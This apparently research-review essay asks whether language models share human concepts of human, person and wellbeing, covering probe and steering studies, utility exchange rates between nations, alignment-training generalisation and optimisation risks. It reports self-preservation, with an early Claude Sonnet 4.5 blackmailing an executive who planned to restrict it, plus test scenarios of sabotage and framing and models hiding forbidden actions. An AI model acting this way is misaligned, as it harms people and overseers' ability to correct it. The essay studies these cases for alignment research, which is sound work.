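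Steering showed that the emotion directions affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened a pleasant emotion such as "blissful" while the model read about an activity, the model became more likely to choose that activity over others. Strengthening "hostile" had the opposite effect. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns don't imply the model feels anything.

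### One direction for 55 kinds of harmful request

Other researchers have looked for a concept of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harm into 55 narrower concepts, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each, they trained probes on the activity of the model Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish ten harmful requests from ten ordinary instructions. The probes were right about 90% of the time on similar requests they hadn't seen.

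The 55 directions were almost the same. In all but one of the model's layers, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among them. When the researchers grouped the directions by similarity, the groups matched the broader types of harm no better than chance.

This could mean that the model has one general concept of harm, but it could also result from how the data was collected. The ordinary instructions all came from one collection and the harmful requests from another, so any difference in style between the two would push all 55 probes in the same direction. The probes averaged only 65% accuracy when Shah and colleagues tested them on harmful requests and school mathematics problems from other sources. In one layer, the words that most strongly triggered the "weapon" probe included "the" and "Halifax" as well as "terrorism".

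The shared direction still had some practical use. Steering Llama away from it almost eliminated harmful answers to one set of requests and slightly reduced the model's general ability. It also roughly halved the success rate of an attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. The same kind of steering did nothing to stop that attack in a second model, Qwen 2 7B.

"Harm" here means requests that a developer wants a model to refuse, which is only loosely related to wellbeing. A user who describes having a kidney stone is suffering but hasn't asked for anything harmful. A model could become very good at recognising forbidden requests without learning much about what makes a life go badly.

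### Pain in the model's role and pain in the user

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied a concept closer to wellbeing. They looked for a representation of pain, including grief and humiliation, in 25 open models. They wrote 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 about other things, such as fear without injury, unpleasant events and harmless bodily sensations. For each model, they subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first to get a pain direction. In every model, a random sentence about pain scored higher along this direction than a random sentence from the other group at least 93% of the time.

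The pain direction is distinct from other unpleasant states partly because of how the researchers built it. The group of sentences they subtracted included ones about negative emotion. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they instead compared sentences about pain and sentences about negative emotion with neutral ones, the similarity rose to 0.77. So the models represent pain largely as a negative emotion, plus something specific to pain.

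Tagliabue and colleagues then measured the directions in 420 short conversations. In some the user insulted, threatened or manipulated the model, and in others the user was in pain, grieving or in crisis. The table gives the average scores, in standard deviations from each model's own average:

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | Suffering in the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
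| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

The pain direction was less active when the user was suffering than in neutral conversations, which scored −0.35. In all 25 models, it scored higher for harm aimed at the model than for the user's suffering. The other two directions did respond to users in distress, so the models detected that something was wrong.

The wording of the conversations doesn't fully explain the result. Kind remarks addressed to the model scored about −0.03. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the pain score's rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half. Directions they built from older word lists, which record only how words occur together, didn't reproduce the gap.

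The findings about Claude suggest that timing could explain why the pain direction didn't respond to users, so the models' concept of pain may not be limited to themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the activity just before the model replied, when it was about to become the present speaker. If pain works like the emotions in Claude, the user's pain would by then have moved to the directions for the other speaker. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't distinguish the model's own pain from that of whoever speaks next. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the fear direction did respond to users when measured at the same point.

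The content of the harm probably matters too. The harm aimed at the model was mostly rejection and contempt, while the users had migraines, bereavements and abusive partners. Conversations in which the user was in physical pain scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 types. When the researchers steered models along the direction, the models wrote about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and almost never about bodies. The direction may represent something like humiliation more than the pain of a broken arm. If so, an AI that cared about what this direction represents would neglect some of the clearest cases of human suffering, even though researchers had labelled it "pain".

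Steering also changed which of two buttons models chose. Models that almost never chose a destructive button without steering often did so when steered, whether it would harm the user, another model or themselves. They chose it far more often than when steered along a typical random direction. This doesn't show that they wanted to cause harm or were trying to escape pain. One steered model often named the harmful button whether asked which was better to press or which was worse, and steered models were less likely than unsteered ones to press a free button that was described as giving relief. The effect appeared only within a narrow range of steering strengths. In 560 trials without steering, insulting a model never led it to choose the destructive button.

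### Representing suffering and caring about it

The closest thing to care in these studies is a direction that Sofroniew and colleagues labelled "loving". They gave Claude eight messages from users in different moods, including one who was frightened of AI and one who complained that its last answer was useless. The "loving" direction became much more active just before every reply. This suggests that training has made the model prepare a warm response even when users are unpleasant to it.

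But a warm response is not a lasting motive to protect someone. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) argues that such findings concern concepts of emotions, which a model can apply to a fictional character as easily as to itself. In Zare's account, an emotion belongs to an agent only if the agent has something at stake, such as its own continued functioning. For the emotion to become part of a stable character, the agent also needs a history that changes how it responds and a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

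An AI might not need all of this to protect people. There is no obvious reason it would need to have anything like a body at stake, and Zare accepts that an AI with a stake in its own survival could be dangerous. But an AI that protects people would need stable motives, and Zare cites a study in which the values language models expressed became less consistent as conversations grew longer.

The experiments on values show how a model's motives can change while its understanding stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues steered models along the direction for a value, the models' decisions in concrete situations changed, but their interpretations of abstract descriptions of the value did not. The interpretations may have stayed the same only because the descriptions were too clear to misread. Even so, a model could still explain equality correctly while giving it more or less weight in its decisions,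 and a developer who tested only its explanations would miss the change.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant at a company. It read emails showing that an executive, Kyle, was about to restrict its abilities and that he was having an affair. The "desperate" direction became very active when the model read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret because exposure would destroy his marriage. It was active again as the model reasoned about its own situation and decided to blackmail him. Strengthening this direction made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" direction made it rarer. The model's activity had reflected Kyle's distress, and the blackmail could work only because exposure would hurt him.

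## How language models weigh human lives and human welfare

If a model has one stable concept of human welfare, it should weigh lives similarly however researchers word the question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure those weights by making models choose between outcomes. They concluded that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Other researchers have disputed almost every part of that claim.

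### From choices to an exchange rate

The researchers described two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries from a terminal illness, and asked the model which it would prefer. It could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options. Some models nearly always picked the same letter when they had no clear preference, and averaging over both orders counts those answers as an even split.

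They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and adjusted the numbers until they fitted the model's choices. Each utility has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ, the cumulative bell curve, turns the gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps bring the probability closer to 100%. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

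U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, and a is how quickly utility rises as the number grows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5 for both of two countries, and that b is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one person in the first country then has a utility of 1. Saving N people in the second has a utility of 0.5 ln N, which equals 1 when N is about 7.4, so the exchange rate is about 7.4 lives to one. If every σ is 1, the model would choose to save one person in the first country over one in the second 76% of the time.

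The exchange rate depends heavily on a. The same 76% preference would give a rate of 2.7 lives to one if a were 1, and 55 to one if a were 0.25. So a high rate may mean that a model strongly favours one country, or only that its choices depend little on how many people would be saved.

The curve is also odd as an account of human welfare, because going from 10 lives to 20 adds the same utility as going from 10,000 to 20,000. But these utilities measure how consistently a model chooses one option over another, so the curve may partly reflect models' difficulty telling large numbers apart.

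### GPT-4o and newer models

GPT-4o's fitted utilities put American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They also implied that the model would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences if asked outright.

The preferences were largely consistent. In tests of 23 models on 500 outcomes of many kinds, the largest models had circular preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings also changed little when the researchers translated the questions or relabelled the options. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another, probably because they had learned from overlapping data. If so, their agreement reflects convergent rather than natural abstraction.

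In late 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to newer models. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people of different races and sexes about equally. The others put a much lower value on white people or on men. The values for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" also differed widely. A commenter pointed out that these are the same people, so the exchange rates must partly reflect the tone of the words. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers led the original study, now publishes exchange rates for more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

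### Preferring news and making a decision

One reader reran the original code and argued that the models interpreted the question differently than the researchers intended. The prompt described two observations and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A model could interpret this as asking which news would be better to hear. News that a Nigerian has survived malaria is good, but the same news about an American might also suggest that malaria is spreading in the United States. A model that weighed both lives equally could therefore still choose the first.

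The reader then rewrote each option to also state who would die. One option might save 600 Christians and let 500 Muslims die, while the other did the reverse. The gaps between nationalities and between religions shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

The study's lead author replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world. People everywhere get terminal illnesses, so learning that some people in a country had one would reveal little else about that country. This addresses the malaria example but doesn't explain why the gaps shrank when the illness stayed the same.

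The reader also questioned the study's claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued healthy years of life for "you" far more than for "you" described as an AI assistant. It may not have taken the plain "you" to mean an AI, in which case its answers are poor evidence of selfishness.

### A neutral option and time to reason

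Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle and a four-point scale with no middle option. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. On the four-point scale, its answers again formed a hierarchy of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model largely constructs its answers to suit the format of the question.

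The hierarchy may still reflect a real leaning, because GPT-4o's forced choices should have averaged out to an even split if it had none. A model that has learned to avoid discriminatory answers would choose "No preference" whether or not it had a leaning. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias in models, reports that adding a neutral option rarely moved the preferences in models' remaining answers by more than five percentage points. GPT-4o left no remaining answers to examine. It probably has both a rule that nationalities count equally and a weak leaning that appears when the format prevents it from following that rule.

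Models seem to weigh lives more equally when they reason before answering. The original study's lead author reported that the exchange rates then came much closer to one, and compared the answers given without and with reasoning to a person's quick and considered judgements. One reader thought this mattered more than the rest of the dispute, because an AI that decides who lives will very likely reason first. Another replied that armies and hospitals might prefer faster models in emergencies. Since the quick and considered answers differ, they can't both express a single fixed weighting of lives.

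### The same choices in an essay, a news article and a video

People mostly use models for particular tasks, and the task can change the weights too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models choices between 50 good and bad outcomes, such as preventing a death in one of seven world regions, receiving money or a nuclear war breaking out. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They could reason briefly before answering.

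The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the order within the "human life" group was the least stable of the six. Its stability varied a lot between models. Between each model's two most different contexts, the rankings of human-life outcomes had a correlation of 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.42 for a Qwen model.

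Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, which they defined more simply as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" given a utility of zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For money and human life, it was 1.89 times the lowest, so the implied price of a life can nearly double from one context to another.

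Some changes in context affected which outcome the model ranked higher. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. The model may have been predicting what a student would argue, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. Either way, a developer who tested the model only without a task would have missed this result.

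These models seem to share a rough ranking that puts saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. The evidence doesn't support fixed numbers for the gaps between these outcomes, or for how much the models value one person's life relative to another's.

### Predicting which life people would choose

A model could lack stable preferences of its own and still know what people prefer. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues tested this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), using 28 short life stories that covered work, family, friendships and death. They varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, then showed pairs of stories to Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the researchers published any results, so it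 couldn't have learned the answers from the survey.

Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a random person's choice more often, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first.

This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's real preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be below 70% or close to 100%.

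Predicting how much people value each part of a life was harder. The table compares the value that GPT-5.4 and the survey respondents placed on two features, measured against income:

| Feature | GPT-5.4 answering directly | GPT-5.4 reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 45% more than people | 127% more than people |
| Less hardship at work | 31% less than people | 75% more than people |

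The differences for direct answers could be due to chance, but the difference for longer life after reasoning could not. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most obvious features of a story, while trading income against years of life may depend more on intuition. Reasoning seems to have made GPT-4o treat nationalities more equally, but it made GPT-5.4 a worse guide to how much people value a long life. Developers can't assume that reasoning always brings a model's answers closer to people's.

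When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as much as people's, and in the opposite direction. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini predicted people's preferences less well.

The most important failure was in predicting individuals' choices. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions about matters such as money, risk and long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved its predictions. GPT-5.4 could apparently predict what a typical American would choose, but not what a particular American would. On average, about a fifth of people really preferred the less popular story, so even an AI that always identified the majority's choice correctly would, by giving it to everyone, give about one person in five the life they liked less.

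The test still gives the best evidence in this group that a model can learn how people trade one part of a life against another without copying a published answer. But it covers only Americans, and only some theories of wellbeing hold that the life someone would choose is the best one for them. It also tests only prediction, and a model could predict people's choices well without having the goal of helping them get what they would choose.

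### Whether models act on their rankings

Mazeika and colleagues found some sign that models act on their utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the fire was hypothetical, and the models had little reason to think it was real.

Models seem less generous when they have something to gain. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to the other player's payoff, and to the environment, in their answers than in their moves.

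In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences could serve as incentives. They fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, mostly of lives saved, grouped by nationality, religion or species. These rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

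Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because entries written after a direct instruction to try hard won 77% of the time against entries written without one. The stakes could also affect their work, since entries written for a sponsor that would fund something harmful won only about 40% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

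That is mildly reassuring about the exchange rates, since no model reliably worked harder to save the nationalities it ranked highest. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although the harmful offers still affected them, perhaps because training had taught them to resist requests connected with harm. But Zhou and Ackerman also found that offering a highly ranked outcome produced no better work than offering nothing, even though the models were consistent about which lives they preferred to save.

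## Whether a shared concept survives greater capability and strong optimisation

Besides training a model to understand people, developers can train it to act well, but this helps only if the training also changes what the model does in situations the developers didn't think to include.

### How far good behaviour spreads from training

At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with invented scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. The researchers then gave copies of it different kinds of extra training:

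| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as the best of the other methods and used far less text, although these conversations looked least like the test. The AI in them took no action and only helped a user think through a hard choice. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit, where training on dilemmas like those in the test had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar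 situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

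So training can teach a model something more general than a list of forbidden acts, but it is less clear that the model learns to care about people. In one published example, a model that has had the advice training decides not to blackmail Kyle, the executive with the affair. It mentions his marriage, but its reasons are mostly about privacy, manipulation, its own integrity and the company's right to decide. Those are good reasons, and a model that acted on them would usually treat people well. But a model motivated to follow fair procedures could act differently from one motivated to protect people when a procedure is cruel or when none applies.

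The good behaviour also depended on the model's role. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model that stops identifying with Claude reverts to behaving like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. If care belongs to a character, it may last only as long as the model keeps playing that character.

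Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that examples of good behaviour don't by themselves determine which values a model learns. They trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them the same examples, and the models could end up with different values. We should expect this if the examples fit several concepts equally well. An example in which a model helps a sick customer could teach it to care about humans, persons or wellbeing. Developers could use the documents to explain which concept they mean and to state, for instance, that newborns count, but they can only address cases they have thought of.

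Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training. Lindsey writes that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who were looking for the methods that worked best and found that the most obvious one worked badly. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, after Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why they behave well when they do.

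### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Even if training attached an AI's care to the right concept, the AI might later replace that concept with another. Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in 2011. It occurs when an agent adopts a better model of the world that doesn't contain the things its goal refers to, so the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI built to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, and the AI's physics treats atoms as the smallest things there are. Then the AI learns that atoms have parts. Its new model contains only protons, neutrons and electrons, so the AI has to work out which arrangements of them are carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but a few have eight neutrons. These heavier atoms form the same bonds, so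 a crystal bonded like diamond could consist entirely of them, but half of its atoms would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The designers' definition doesn't settle whether this crystal counts as diamond, because they wrote it in terms of a simpler physics.

De Blanc proposed translating between the two models by comparing how they behave. Each model consists of a set of states and the chances that an action will lead from one state to another. The agent looks for the translation under which those chances agree as closely as possible. It then values each new state s by averaging the values of the old states that s translates into:

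V_new(s) = Σ t(s → o) × V_old(o)

Here t(s → o) is the share of s that the translation assigns to the old state o.

Suppose an AI's old model gives "person" a value of 1 and "no person" a value of 0, and its new model also includes digital copies of people. If the old model covered only conversations, a copy behaves just like a person, so translating the old values into the new model gives the copy a value of 1. If the old model also covered what happens when someone runs out of air, the copy matches "person" less closely and might get a value of 0.6. The same copy's value therefore depends on which actions the old model happened to include, which has no obvious bearing on how anyone should treat the copy.

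Researchers disagree about how often a very capable AI would need new concepts. Physicists needed new concepts to make better predictions. Newton's theory left a small part of the shift in Mercury's orbit unexplained (about 43 arcseconds a century), and Einstein explained it by treating gravity as the curvature of spacetime. An AI that predicted people much better than we do might similarly stop thinking in terms of moods and beliefs, and use quantities that nobody has named.

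The usual reply is that the old concepts would remain available, just as Newtonian mechanics is still available to physicists. An AI could keep using "person" when it talked to us or needed a quick prediction.

This is a good answer to the worry that an AI would stop understanding us, but it is less reassuring about what the AI would care about. When Newton's and Einstein's theories give different predictions for Mercury's orbit, physicists use Einstein's. An AI that regarded "person" as a rough version of some better concept might likewise use the better concept wherever the two differed. To protect the people we want it to protect, it would have to keep using our concept for its goals even after finding one that was more useful for prediction.

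Some concepts don't survive even as approximations. Chemists once explained burning with phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things, and dropped the idea when they learned that burning uses up oxygen. "Human" is probably safe from this, since people would still be related organisms with similar bodies whatever physicists discovered about matter. "Person" might split, as "jade" did when a chemist found that the word covered two different minerals. An AI might then keep separate concepts for beings that can suffer and beings that can answer for their actions, and have to decide which beings its care applied to. "Wellbeing" is at greater risk, since even Bishop, who thinks it consists of real causal networks, accepts that it might not exist.

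### Searching for extreme cases

An AI could keep its concepts unchanged and still choose badly when it optimises for them. Suppose an AI scores possible futures for wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10. Its scores match ours, except that one future in 10,000 gets a score of 20 by mistake. Developers who checked 1,000 futures at random would have a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But an AI that searched a million futures for the highest score would come across about 100 mistakes and almost certainly choose one of them. If it chose at random from the best-scoring tenth instead, it would choose a mistake about one time in a thousand.

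Image classifiers fail in much the same way, as the post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out with its example of the apple and the toaster. The post describes a remedy from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), which argues that people and classifiers agree on most images and that only an active search will reveal the exceptions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed their classifiers each picture at several resolutions and added small random shifts that imitate eye movements.

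To see what the classifiers had learned, the researchers started with a plain grey picture and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the score for one category. With an ordinary classifier, this usually produces a pattern that looks like noise to people, but theirs produced recognisable pictures. Two other classifiers also classified the apple picture as an apple. One of them classified the girl picture as a girl, and the other classified it as a woman.

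But the remedy was weaker than it seemed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tried to fool such classifiers without changing any part of a picture by more than about 3% of the full range of brightness. Standard attacks had left the classifiers correct on 62% of pictures in a set with ten categories, and on 48% in a set with a hundred. Their attacks reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. People could make sense of some of the changes, such as those that turned a cat into a dog, but not of others.

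A classifier's highest-scoring picture of an apple can therefore look right to people even though the classifier also labels as apples many things that no person would. An AI trying to create the best possible human lives would look for whatever scored highest on its concept. If it were instead trying to use as few resources as possible on keeping humans, it would look for the least resource-intensive thing that still counted as human under its concept. The image results suggest that developers could make the highest-scoring cases look right without eliminating these low-resource imitations.

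*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the lesson to moral concepts. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, has led some people to think that training can find a general concept of goodness. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) compares what Opus and an average person would each want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The researcher finds the choice close and would probably pick Opus, but is still very worried about aligning future systems.

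If that concept of goodness is natural, it would be safer to let AIs make more of our decisions. Further training might even do harm if it pulled such an AI away from goodness and towards its developers' narrower aims. If the concept is only convergent, even a genuinely good Opus could become unreliable under strong optimisation. The post therefore treats further reinforcement learning as a risk, since it is itself a search for whatever scores highest.

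The comparison with images is only suggestive, because a language model can consider whether a strange case is a trick and an image classifier can't. For "human", an AI could also check the genome, anatomy and ancestry of a doubtful case, and something that fooled one test might fail another. "Person" has fewer checks, because people disagree about which tests matter. The comparison is most worrying for "wellbeing". Anyone can see that a picture of noise isn't an apple, but people might disagree about whether an AI's idea of a perfect life had gone wrong.

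### A narrow target

Soares and Yudkowsky think that even a small error in an AI's values could be disastrous. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It works out the best possible day and makes everyone repeat it for ever. They don't expect this outcome, because anyone who could give an AI all the other values could probably also prevent this mistake. They use the example to show why an AI that acts well 95% of the time might not give people 95% of a good future.

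An AI's other preferences could also distort its care, which is why Soares and Yudkowsky's imagined AI edits the people it preserves. Suppose an AI wants people to get what they want, but also prefers them to be calm and predictable. It could satisfy both preferences by editing people until they wanted calm, predictable lives, then giving them those lives.

The phrase "free people getting what they want" also doesn't settle how an AI should treat people who change their minds. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that lets humanity develop but nudges each change towards the AI's own tastes. They imagine another that copies everyone into a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first few people to master the controls rule the others for ever. They also doubt that an AI would come to prefer that free people get what they want just because the idea appears in its training data, or that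 it would keep that preference once it began to modify itself.

A concept slightly different from ours might be good enough, because the humans an AI most preferred might still be human in the ways that matter to us. This is fairly plausible for the concept "human". An AI that wanted the clearest possible examples would presumably choose beings with ordinary human bodies and minds over puppets, though one that wanted to save resources could engineer borderline cases instead. But even the clearest examples needn't be the people who exist now. An AI could replace all eight billion of us with humans it considered more typical, and then look after the replacements very well.

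The reply has a similar weakness when applied to "person". The persons an AI favours most might be more rational and self-aware than anyone alive today. Some philosophers might welcome such beings, but by that standard newborns and people with dementia would be poor examples of persons, and the rest of us might not be especially good ones.

The reply mostly fails for "wellbeing". Theories of wellbeing that agree about illness and hunger disagree about extreme cases, and optimisation leads to extreme cases. A hedonist AI might rank a life in Nozick's experience machine highest, though most philosophers would refuse to enter the machine.

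### Deferring to people who already exist

An AI may need much less precise concepts if it defers to actual people instead of creating whatever it thinks is best for them. The AI that made everyone repeat the same day could have avoided its mistake without understanding novelty, if it had noticed and cared that people were asking it to stop.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't think current training methods could reliably produce such an AI. They consider it more important that an AI let people correct its mistakes, even when the correction would greatly change what it does. This is hard because accepting such a correction makes an AI worse at pursuing its present goal. They expect the willingness to accept correction to become harder to preserve as AIs grow more capable.

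Some evidence suggests that training can encourage deference in present models. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on similar dilemmas, they got the best results after telling the model that wrote the responses to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. In the example about Kyle, the model also accepts the company's decision to shut it down. But that model was in a fictional office and had few ways to resist, so the result doesn't show that a much more powerful AI would do the same.

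Deference works best with the concept "human". The AI would only have to recognise the people alive now, and all the main definitions of the species include every one of them. It would not need to know what the ideal human is like. It also would not need to know whether someone with a heavily edited genome would count until such a person existed, and by then it could ask people.

To defer to people about what "person" means, the AI would first have to know whom to ask. A vote couldn't settle this, because the AI would have to decide beforehand who could vote. Newborns and patients with advanced dementia can't say what they want, so someone would have to speak for them, and the AI would need some reason to listen. The same would be true of animals, if they counted.

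Deferring to people's own choices avoids much of the dispute between theories of wellbeing. The AI wouldn't have to decide whether Marta, the contented woman in the restrictive country, was really doing well. It could tell her about other ways of living, offer to help, and let her choose. But a powerful AI could persuade people to want almost anything, so their agreement would mean little unless the AI also cared about how it got that agreement. Even telling Marta about universities might change what she wanted. The AI would have to distinguish informing her from manipulating her, and people disagree about that distinction too.
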